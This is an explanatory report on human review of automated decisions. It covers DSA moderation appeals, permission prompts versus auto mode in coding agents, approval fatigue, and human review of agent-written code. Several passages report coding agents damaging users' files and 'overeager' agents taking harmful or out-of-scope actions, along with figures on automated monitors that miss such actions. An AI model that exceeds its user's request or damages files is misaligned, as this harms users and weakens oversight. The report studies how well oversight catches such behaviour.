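In the first quarter of 2020, when users could appeal, Facebook restored about 3% of the alleged terrorist content it removed. While appeals were unavailable, it restored about 6% (533,000 of 8.7 million pieces) without any user asking, according to figures from the digital rights group EFF. A platform can therefore find some of its own mistakes, and a count of successful appeals does not include those corrections.

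### Complaints that software can't decide alone

The DSA gives users in the EU a right to challenge moderation decisions through the platform's own complaint system. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) does not make clear whether a person must review each complaint. Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman, in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024), argue that the law requires human supervision of the complaint system as a whole. They cite Recital 58, in the law's explanatory preamble, which applies the human review requirement to "systems". On this reading, experts could check representative samples of decisions and use them to improve the software. However, the law's own article on complaints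 refers to "decisions", which gives some support to the stricter reading that a person must review each one.

Griffin and Stallman also object to individual review on practical grounds. They argue that platforms make too many decisions to review each one, and that overworked moderators tend to approve whatever the software decided. They make an exception for users who lose an entire account, who they think should generally be able to reach a person.

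Facebook's complaints for the first half of 2025 give an idea of the workload.

| Subject of the complaint | Complaints | Decisions reversed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminated account | 3.80 million | 862,000 | 23% |
| Removed post or comment | 2.25 million | 786,000 | 35% |
| Reported content that Facebook left up | 1.94 million | 190,000 | 10% |
| Removed sales listing | 0.14 million | 12,000 | 8% |

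Reviewing each of these 8.1 million complaints by hand for one minute would take about 136,000 hours, or 150 full-time reviewers for six months. Five minutes each would take about 750 reviewers, plus some spare capacity to keep the queue short, which is still less than a tenth of the reviewers Meta lists for EU languages. The number of complaints alone therefore doesn't make individual review impractical, although Griffin and Stallman's concern about quality remains.

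At Zefr's 65 cents an item, reviewing every complaint would cost about $5.3 million for the half-year, or just under $3 for each reversal. This is an estimate, not Meta's actual spending, and an account termination probably takes longer to assess than a one-minute video.

Meta doesn't report how many complaints a person decided. Decisions on complaints took a median of 0.9 hours across Facebook and Instagram, compared with 9.2 hours for the notices that Facebook reviews manually. Software may settle many complaints, or reviewers may reach them sooner. The reversals therefore measure corrections by the complaint system as a whole, and people may have made only some of them.

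Reversal rates also vary with the reason for removal. The rates here are the number of restored posts divided by the number of complaints, and a few restorations resulted from complaints made in an earlier period.

| Reason for removal | Share of removals by automation | Share of complaints that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 99% | 27% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 55% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 12% |
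| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 16% |

Complaints succeeded more often where software had made nearly all the removals. People may make fewer mistakes than software, or a second reviewer may be reluctant to overrule the first. The categories also differ in difficulty. Two people will usually agree that a holiday photo isn't pornography, but they may disagree about whether a joke is an insult.

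Users challenged 165 million decisions across all platforms in the DSA's first two years, and platforms reversed about 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). At Tumblr, a smaller network, 43% of appeals succeeded in the first half of 2025, according to *Report Appeals* by its owner, Automattic. Automattic promises in its *Digital Services Act* that a person will review every appeal, but Tumblr's user base and the kinds of appeal it receives also differ, so the promised review may not explain the higher rate.

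Outside bodies find further mistakes. According to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, they reviewed more than 1,800 disputes and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they resolved. Users cared enough to pursue these cases, so the rate among ordinary complaints is probably lower.

The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's mechanisms for challenging moderation decisions don't comply with the Digital Services Act, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. If the finding stands, Meta's complaint figures may understate how many users would challenge decisions under a compliant system.

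### Fewer moderators at TikTok

TikTok has cut its EU moderation staff by 41% since the first half of 2024, while automating more removals. The sources for the table are Kroet's *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (2024), TikTok (2024) and several reports by Social Media Today.

| Period | EU moderators | Removals without human review |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | 6,354 | 80% |
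| End of 2024 | 5,807 | Not given |
| Second half of 2025 | 3,674 | 93.8% |
| First half of 2026 | 3,738 | 94.1% |

The 80% figure covers only videos, so it isn't strictly comparable with the later figures. Most of the staff decline happened in 2025, and TikTok added 64 moderators in the first half of 2026.

EU law did not prevent TikTok from dismissing its entire moderation team of 300 in the Netherlands in 2024. The European Parliament question *Lay-off of TikTok’s entire content moderation team in the Netherlands* asked whether a platform could handle complaints properly without dedicated staff who knew the language and context. Virkkunen (2025), in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*, replied that the DSA sets no specific rules on moderation resources and allows automated moderation. A platform can therefore save on routine review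 but may still have to keep people for complaints.

TikTok says its automated decisions remained accurate, reporting that 97.6% of those made in the second half of 2025 were confirmed as correct, according to Social Media Today. Trujillo and colleagues give 97.6% as TikTok's precision, the share of its removals that were justified, and 91.8% as its overall accuracy. TikTok (2025) had claimed 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025. The company may have defined accuracy differently in the two periods, so the lower figure isn't good evidence that quality fell along with staffing.

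If 2.4% of automated removals were still wrong in the first half of 2026, TikTok wrongly removed about 2.3 million uploads in the EU. Having a person check all 98 million automated removals at Zefr's price would cost about $64 million for the half-year, or 34 cents for each of TikTok's 189 million EU users. That is about $27 per wrongful removal found, if reviewers recognize every one. Reviewing only complaints, at the same price and with Facebook's overall success rate, would cost about a tenth as much per correction, but it wouldn't help users who never complain.

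## Permission prompts in coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. Suppose a developer asks one to fix a failing test. The agent reads the code, works out a change, and then needs to run a command. It first shows the developer a permission prompt containing the command, then waits for approval of that one action. The developer can approve the command, reject it, or tell the agent to stop asking about commands of that kind.

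A permission prompt is a blocking review that comes up far more often than an underwriter's signature. A single session can produce hundreds of prompts, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging users' files.

### Replacing the user's answer

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, prompts developers in Manual mode for approval before most file edits, shell commands and network requests, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*. In auto mode, a second AI model decides whether to approve these actions.

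Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the steps. Actions that only read or search files run without review, and so do edits inside the project folder, which the developer can check later. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to the second model. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment that leans toward blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it flags. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the developer.

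OpenAI's agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, and needs approval only to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI staff, illustrates the effect of automated approval with 10,000 actions from the company's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a user. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the 720 and denied seven. After those denials, the agent found another way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. An agent that needs human approval would therefore complete about 14 actions between interruptions, compared with more than 3,000 under automated review. The ratio depends on the work and on how restrictive the user makes the sandbox.

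### The time a prompt takes

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, timed people without software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Those who had to approve every action spent 142 seconds on approvals, or about eight seconds per prompt. Another group reviewed only the 10 actions that a model hadn't already cleared, and spent 120 seconds. If the groups were otherwise alike, the other eight prompts took less than three seconds each on average.

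At eight seconds each, OpenAI's 720 prompts would take 96 minutes. At the underwriters' wage of $45 an hour, that is $72, or 10 cents a prompt. The true cost is probably higher, because developers usually earn more and may also need time to resume their work after each prompt.

A permission prompt delays work much longer when nobody is there to answer it. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's collection of customer stories, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro describes starting an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests (code changes proposed for review). If the agent had needed approval at 10:05 p.m. and the engineer had come back at 8 a.m., it would have waited nearly ten hours for an eight-second decision.

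SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project, used logs from actual use to time about 338,000 Codex actions. The wait around each action averaged 1.38 seconds, with a median of 0.16, and exceeded 10 seconds for one action in a hundred. These figures are an upper limit on the ordinary approval delay because they also include start-up and scheduling. Most of the actions evidently needed no human answer, so the average is a poor guide to the delay for a developer who approves everything by hand.

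The project also found that people account for 64.3% of the time in a coding session, even with each pause capped at an hour. The model's writing takes 13.6% and running tools takes 22.1%. The human share includes time spent reading results and deciding what to ask for next, which would remain without permission prompts.

### Approving 97% of prompts

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company's earlier figure was 93%. When the agent presents a plan instead, users reject it 39% of the time.

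If nearly every command is harmless, a careful reviewer would approve nearly every one, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of requests, more than Claude Code's users do, though the two products require approval for different actions.

Users' efforts to avoid prompts are better evidence of carelessness. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users had approved every command beginning with "python".

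Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described what is usually called approval fatigue. They said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when they were short of time. Of the 16 people in the user study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of them.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without a close look, possibly because they use agents more,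 although the link remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for usage.

User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports of damaged files. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval of everything, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making clear how it would affect the files.

### The 25% difference in output

Anthropic reports that among customers on its Team and Enterprise plans, auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests. This figure doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference. If it caused all of it, a firm that kept manual prompts would ship 20% fewer pull requests than an equally staffed rival using auto mode, which would be a large competitive disadvantage.

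When Anthropic published it on 7 August 2026, users still had to choose auto mode themselves. Suppose half of a company's developers run several agents at once and open ten pull requests a week, while the other half open eight. The busier half see the most prompts, so they have the most reason to switch to auto mode. They would open 25% more pull requests than their colleagues even if auto mode had no effect. Teams with good automated tests might also adopt it sooner because mistakes are less risky for them, and those teams may well ship faster anyway.

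The comparison could also understate the gain from auto mode. Some non-adopters were presumably bypassing permission checks altogether, so they weren't waiting for prompts either. The gain might be larger relative to only those developers who answer every prompt. Anthropic doesn't define the comparison group or describe any controls for these possible biases.

A corrected typo and a month's work also count equally in a tally of pull requests, and someone still has to review the finished code in each one.

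Anthropic's rollout of auto mode allows a better test. On 14 August auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise customers still had to opt in. Comparing how output changed in the Team and Enterprise groups around that date would remove much of the self-selection, provided nothing else affected only one of the groups. Randomly assigning the default would be an even better test.

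### A dangerous command and 1,053 testers

To compare catch rates, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

Testers stopped the command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked it in 937 (89%). In 800 cases auto mode blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in six the tester stopped a command that auto mode had allowed. Both stopped the command in 137 cases, and both missed it in 110. Requiring approval from the tester as well as from auto mode would have raised the catch rate only from 89% to 89.6%.

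The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous prompt. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may simply have been those who clicked through them fastest.

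The testers may have done worse than developers would with their own code. They had no project, customers or colleagues to protect, and a vendor was paying them to finish tasks, which gave them some reason to hurry. On the other hand, they knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful, although they didn't know what the study measured. The true catch rate at work could be a good deal higher than 13.6%, but it would have to be more than six times higher to match auto mode's.

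Anthropic was also justifying a change to its own product, and the study covers only commands that its designers considered clearly dangerous. It doesn't report how often the testers stopped harmless commands. In an earlier Anthropic test on 10,000 actions by its employees, auto mode's automated check blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The developer Simon Willison accepted that constant prompts don't produce safe behavior, but noted that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands and asked for more independent confirmation (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

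Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker than the experiment because developers choose between manual approval and auto mode to suit the job. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But an engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If others do the same, manual sessions would contain more serious harm because the work is more dangerous.

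### Why catch rates vary so widely

Other tests give very different results, for people and for automated checks.

Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's simulation went beyond the user's request, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. People who were asked to approve each action stopped 59.6% of these, more than four times the testers' rate. They saw few prompts, written in plain language, and should have rejected more than a third of them. A developer who sees hundreds of harmless commands in a row has much less reason to expect a bad one. Yan's participants also made false holds, rejecting about 6% of the actions that the task required.

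*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on tasks that deliberately left the permitted scope vague. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded that scope and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable actions that it examined. The paper attributes the gap between these results and Anthropic's own figures to the different workload.

| Test | Who decides | Share of bad actions stopped |
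|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one clearly dangerous command per tester | Professional testers | 13.6% |
| Anthropic, the same commands | Auto mode | 89% |
| Anthropic, 52 real actions by overeager agents | Auto mode | 83% |
| Ji and colleagues, deliberately vague tasks | Auto mode | 19% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, synthetic overeager actions | OpenAI's automated reviewer | 90.3% |
| Yan, seven unrequested everyday actions | People who approve every action | 59.6% |
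| Yan, the same actions | People, after a model clears the easy cases | 53.9% |

Nobody has compared people with auto mode on the vague tasks, where people might do better because they know what they meant. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who reviews every action carefully.

Blocking an action is useful only if the agent would otherwise have done harm. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted harmful outcomes on tasks designed to tempt an agent into a damaging mistake. With the rules from Anthropic's auto mode, 14.8% of tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7% without any checks. The study ran those rules on an OpenAI model, so the result may not match Anthropic's product.

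The lower the catch rate, the more time a person spends answering prompts for each dangerous one caught. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous (an invented figure), a person who stopped 13.6% of the dangerous ones would answer about 7,400 prompts per catch. At eight seconds a prompt, that would take about 16 hours. At Yan's 59.6% catch rate, it would take under four.

### How experienced users supervise

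*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study Anthropic did before auto mode existed, examines how people's habits change as they use Claude Code. It covers late 2025 and early 2026, when manual approval was the default, and measures turns, the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping.

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, while the longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Most turns were therefore still brief, and long unattended runs like the one at Nuro were rare.

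| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions that approve everything automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Experienced users shifted from approving actions before they ran to monitoring the agent as it worked, and they interrupted it more often. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

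The comparison doesn't track the same people over time. Users who reach 750 sessions differ from those who give up after ten, and they may take on harder tasks that need more correction. A higher interruption rate also doesn't mean that users catch a larger share of problems. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

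Watching agents also takes effort. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 83% said agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least half of the ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. A firm that removes the prompts and expects its developers to keep watching saves the waiting time but not all of the labor.

### Small approvals and substantial ones

Users rejected plans 13 times as often as individual commands. This must be partly because plans give people more to disagree with. A developer can reject a plan for being too complicated, or because a better idea has just come up, even if the plan poses no danger. The 39% shows that people who approve commands with little scrutiny will still read and change something substantial, but it doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous actions.

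A plan also comes at a convenient time. Reading one might take as long as answering 40 prompts at eight seconds each, which is a little over five minutes. But the developer reads the plan at the start, while still at the desk, whereas any of the prompts can stop the agent after the developer has left.

Reviewing an agent's plan can catch the mistakes that developers most often step in to correct. In the same survey, 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone the wrong way, and 54% because it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% intervened over a risky or destructive command. 65% said an agent should check in about changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% said it should do so when instructions are ambiguous.

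A plan can't list every command the agent will run, so a user who approves only the plan relies on something else to stop a bad command. After Claude Code presents a plan, the first option it offers the user is to approve the plan and continue in auto mode.

Yan's study suggests that a firm can't make people more careful simply by showing them fewer prompts. The group with 10 prompts stopped slightly fewer of the unrequested actions than the group with 18. A third group wrote their own rules in advance and saw about 11 prompts each, but stopped only about 40% of the unrequested actions. Most of their rules told the assistant to ask, and when it did, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. However, 18 prompts may be too few for fatigue to set in, and Yan assigned some of the third group without randomizing.

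## Human review of code written by agents

A coding agent that never stops for approval while it works may still have to wait at the end, because a person normally reviews its finished change before it becomes part of the product.

### From a change to a release

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes the usual path from writing code to releasing it on GitHub, the dominant site for software projects. Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a password reset page to a shop's website. The agent works on a branch, a separate copy of the code, and saves its progress in commits, small bundles of related edits. When it finishes, it opens a pull request, a request to merge the branch into the main code. Another developer reads the change and may comment, ask for corrections or approve it. Someone then merges the branch, and the team later packages the merged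 changes into a release that customers can use.

The agent speeds up only the steps before the review. If pull requests arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, the finished code waits in a growing queue, and customers may get it no sooner than before.

Anthropic also predicts that if people can't keep up with Claude's code, human review "will become the bottleneck to AI development" (quoted in Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). That is a vendor's forecast, but one company's records show what happened when its developers began to write code much faster.

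### A company that ordered twice the output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests per person within a year by using AI. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the company's records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company took no part in the analysis.

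The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The number of active developers also grew, so total pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1, while the number of people reviewing them rose by a factor of only 1.5. By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
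|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

He et al. report that the load per reviewer doubled. They calculated load by dividing all pull requests, including those no person looked at, by the number of reviewers. The number of pull requests that people reviewed rose about 2.4-fold, or 1.6-fold per reviewer. The number without any human review rose roughly ninefold.

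The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers were therefore probably spending less time on each change, though, as with permission prompts, approval alone doesn't prove carelessness.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much output the company would have lost by keeping its old standard. If it had kept human review at 89% of pull requests, and its staff had reviewed only as many as they actually did, it would have handled about 24% fewer pull requests. Keeping written comments at 39% would have meant about 46% fewer, though still 1.7 times as many as before the order. The company could also have kept both its standard and its output by moving developers from writing code to reviewing it or by hiring, but that would have required more labor.

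AI may not have caused the whole increase in output, because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how heavily to use them. He et al.'s main estimate, which compares developers within the same month, is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. They also consider the company an unusually favorable case, with many new projects and generous budgets.

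### The delay for AI-written changes

He and colleagues compared AI-labeled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, and adjusted for the size of the change. The table gives their estimates for the period after the order.

| Phase | AI-labeled pull requests compared with others |
|---|---|
| First commit to opening the pull request | About 3% shorter |
| Opening to first human review | About 15% longer |
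| First human review to merging or closing | About 20% longer |
| First commit to merging or closing | About 22% longer |

The total can exceed every phase because the figures are averages of percentage differences. The first phase excludes any time the agent saved before the first commit, so the table doesn't show that AI made the whole job slower.

AI-labeled changes received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. He et al. conclude that reviewers engaged with them more, not that authors had more to redo. Developers may also have used AI for more complicated changes, which would take longer to review regardless of who wrote them.

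The company eventually shortened its queue and reduced its average delay by sending fewer changes through careful review. At the peak in 2025, one merged pull request in ten took longer than about 66 hours from first commit to merging, a figure that fell in early 2026. Among pull requests with a written human comment, however, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours before the surge, more than 114 at its peak, and still more than 73 in 2026. The changes that still went through careful review were probably harder than before, which may account for some of the ten-hour increase from before the surge.

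These hours are mostly elapsed time, not labor. He and colleagues had no record of how long reviewers spent reading, so they couldn't calculate a cost per review. They report that the company spent $856 per developer on Claude Code in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. At the underwriters' wage of $45 an hour, $19 pays for about 26 minutes of reading, and programmers usually earn more. A careful review could therefore cost as much as the AI that wrote the change.

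### What the revert rate can show

When a merged change causes trouble, developers can undo it with another pull request, called a revert. As human review decreased, the share of pull requests that were reverts stayed about the same, declining slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same project. Both measures should have risen if lighter review had let through a lot of obviously broken code.

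The result is much weaker evidence for dropping human review altogether. People still reviewed 68% of pull requests, and the company had added automated review to most of them. Staff probably let the safest changes skip human review, which would keep reverts low even if review mattered a lot for the rest. He and colleagues didn't compare human-reviewed changes with similar changes that skipped human review. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the human reviews that were dropped may never have caught much.

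More mistakes may also have reached customers without causing reverts. A team reverts a change only if somebody notices the problem and finds it easier to undo the change than to repair it, and agents make repairs easier. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times at the April 2026 level of AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They didn't have the company's list of reported bugs, so they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. They also identified fixes by title, and AI tools write clearer titles than people do, which may have inflated the count.

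Revert counts also don't capture damage that takes time to appear. A security flaw can go unnoticed for months, and code that nobody understands causes problems only when someone has to change it. Reverts per developer rose by about 1.4 times, but other pull requests grew faster, so reverts made up a smaller share of the total.

A company could measure the catch rate directly by randomly assigning pull requests of similar risk to automated review with or without human review. It would then need to count outages, security problems and repair work for a year or more.

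### Review rates across 224 organizations

Bodkin and colleagues studied public projects from 224 organizations that develop AI or run prominent AI projects. They looked for traces of AI, such as a commit signed by Claude or a branch name that begins with "codex/", and found them in 17% of pull requests by the second quarter of 2026. They counted a merged pull request as reviewed if a person other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks of its creation.

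In June 2026, people reviewed 71.2% of merged pull requests with traces of AI and 78.8% of the others. The median monthly gap since October 2025 was 8.1 percentage points. These figures exclude 42 very high-volume accounts, which Bodkin and colleagues analyzed separately.

The gap disappears when each project counts in proportion to its number of regular contributors instead of its number of pull requests. On that basis, the June rates were 78.1% with AI and 78.2% without. An invented example with two projects shows how this can happen:

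| | Large project | Small project | All pull requests pooled | Weighted by contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | 50 | 5 | | |
| AI-assisted pull requests | 100, of which 80% reviewed | 100, of which 60% reviewed | 70% reviewed | 78% reviewed |
| Other pull requests | 900, of which 80% reviewed | 100, of which 60% reviewed | 78% reviewed | 78% reviewed |

Each project reviews AI-assisted changes at the same rate as its other changes. The pooled gap appears because the small project reviews a smaller share of all its changes and produces half of the AI-assisted ones. In the real data, too, much of the gap seems to come from where people use AI most, rather than from reviewers approving AI-assisted changes with little or no scrutiny.

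The pooled rate better measures how much AI-assisted code enters these projects without human review, while the weighted rate better measures whether a typical contributor's project applies a lower standard to it. The weighted estimates are uncertain by about four points in either direction, so a small difference in standards could still exist. The comparison group also contains AI-written code that was not identifiable as such, which would make any true difference look smaller.

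The human review rate for the 42 high-volume accounts, each of which merged at least 300 pull requests in at least one quarter, fell from about 50% in early 2024 to 20% in June 2026. Their share of merged pull requests rose from about 5% to 15%. Bodkin and colleagues selected these accounts by volume, so some may run simple scripts rather than AI agents. Part of the fall comes from projects that were new or had been less active. In projects active throughout the study, people still reviewed 44% of these accounts' pull requests in June.

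Outside those accounts, the projects largely kept reviewing changes, but reviewers commented less per line. The review rate for pull requests without traces of AI was about the same in June 2026 as in early 2024. But comments per thousand lines of reviewed code fell from about 4.0 to 1.8, and to 1.4 for AI-assisted changes. Longer changes explain some of this drop, because the line count includes computer-generated files that nobody needs to discuss.

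Other studies of public projects give different figures for how often agents' work goes unreviewed. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by agents and found no recorded review for 61%. Another 23% were reviewed only by other agents, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 16%. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agents' pull requests without review fell from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026, slightly below the share for people's pull requests, about 14%. The samples differ, and practice was changing quickly, so a single average is a poor guide to any particular firm.

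*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* also reports that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's in every month, whereas He and colleagues found a delay for AI-authored work. The faster merging is a difference in medians, and could come from agents doing simpler work or from projects reviewing it less. He and colleagues compared work by the same author and adjusted for size, so their figure is more useful for estimating how much AI authorship adds to the wait.

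### Extra rounds of review

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied 278,790 review conversations and found that reviewing AI-written code takes 11.8% more rounds. Several papers cite this finding. A round is an exchange in a conversation, so the figure doesn't mean that reviewers spent 11.8% more time.

Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 rounds, so the increase is about a fifth of a round per conversation. Some of it comes from the agents' replies. Two-thirds of the conversations about AI-written code continued after the reviewer's first comments, with an agent taking part. An agent that answers "fixed" within seconds adds a round but may save the reviewer from having to follow up with a colleague. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written changes took longer without more rounds of revision, so counting rounds is a poor way to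 measure delay or labor.

How a change is presented probably matters more than the number of replies. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with code review experience. Respondents were willing to review an AI-written change if it had a limited scope, a stated reason, evidence of testing and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code afterwards. Without these, the reviewer has to work out what the change is for and whether anybody has checked it. Rahman and colleagues call this extra work "reviewability debt". The survey records opinions, so it doesn't show how much time a better explanation saves.

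A firm can therefore make human review less burdensome by having agents submit smaller changes with test results attached. Many public projects require some human involvement anyway. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects. Of these, 118 had a policy on AI contributions, and 74% of those policies required a person to be involved.

### From more code to more releases

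Demirer and colleagues measured how much of an increase in coding carries through to finished software. They combined public GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's data on AI use, and matched people who adopted a tool with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table adds up their estimates for autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

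| Output per developer | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests opened | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, including review.

Review can't explain all of the 150-percentage-point gap between the growth in commits and the growth in releases. The number of pull requests opened rose by about 150%, which was 30 points less than the rise in commits, so that part of the gap arose before a reviewer could see the code. At most 120 points, or four-fifths of the gap, arose during review or afterward.

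The true share is probably much smaller. A team that releases an update every month can put twice as many changes into each one without making more releases. People also have to test the software and decide what is worth releasing. Demirer and colleagues counted pull requests when they were opened rather than when they were merged, so their estimates don't separate review from these later steps.

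Data from He and colleagues suggest that little of the drop may come from changes that never merge. At their company, the share of pull requests that merged fell from 91% to 85% while output doubled. If the same had happened on GitHub, merged pull requests would have risen about 2.3 times, so most of the drop from 2.5 to 1.3 would have come after merging. But their company had relaxed its human review, and a company with stricter review might have seen a larger drop before merging.

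Demirer and colleagues also fitted a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage's output rises by a factor A and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output rises by a factor

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly a stage's output depends on the previous stage's output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of that earlier output can replace human effort. The best fit has θ at about 0.75 and σ at about 0.25, so extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. With those values, doubling one stage's output raises the next stage's output by 43%, and even an unlimited supply raises it by only 59%. An unautomated step limits the speed-up of a serial process in a similar way.

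The human effort in this model includes design and coordination as well as review, so 0.25 doesn't measure review alone. Demirer and colleagues fitted the model only to autocomplete, which helps only with writing code, and they call the result suggestive. Agents produced more commits and pull requests than the model predicted, probably because they also do some of the work at those stages.

The developers weren't assigned tools at random, and people may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. That is far below the effect of the AI agents, but it suggests that part of the measured increase in coding could have causes other than the agents.

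The extra software hasn't gained many extra users either. New iPhone and iPad apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are worse or customers haven't discovered them. In either case, a firm that holds back a change for review loses sales only if customers would have wanted the change sooner, so a 24% cut in pull requests could cost it much less than 24% of its revenue.

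## Expert review of AI work in other professions

Accountants, lawyers and nurses also check work that AI has drafted, usually without the automated tests that help programmers. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) estimated how long experts need to complete 220 tasks from 44 occupations and measured how long experts take to check an AI's version. The researchers work at OpenAI, which sells the models they tested, but their results are much less flattering to the models once they include review time.

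### One task through the formula

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own jobs. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Other experts in the same occupation then ranked the AI's version against the human one without knowing which was which.

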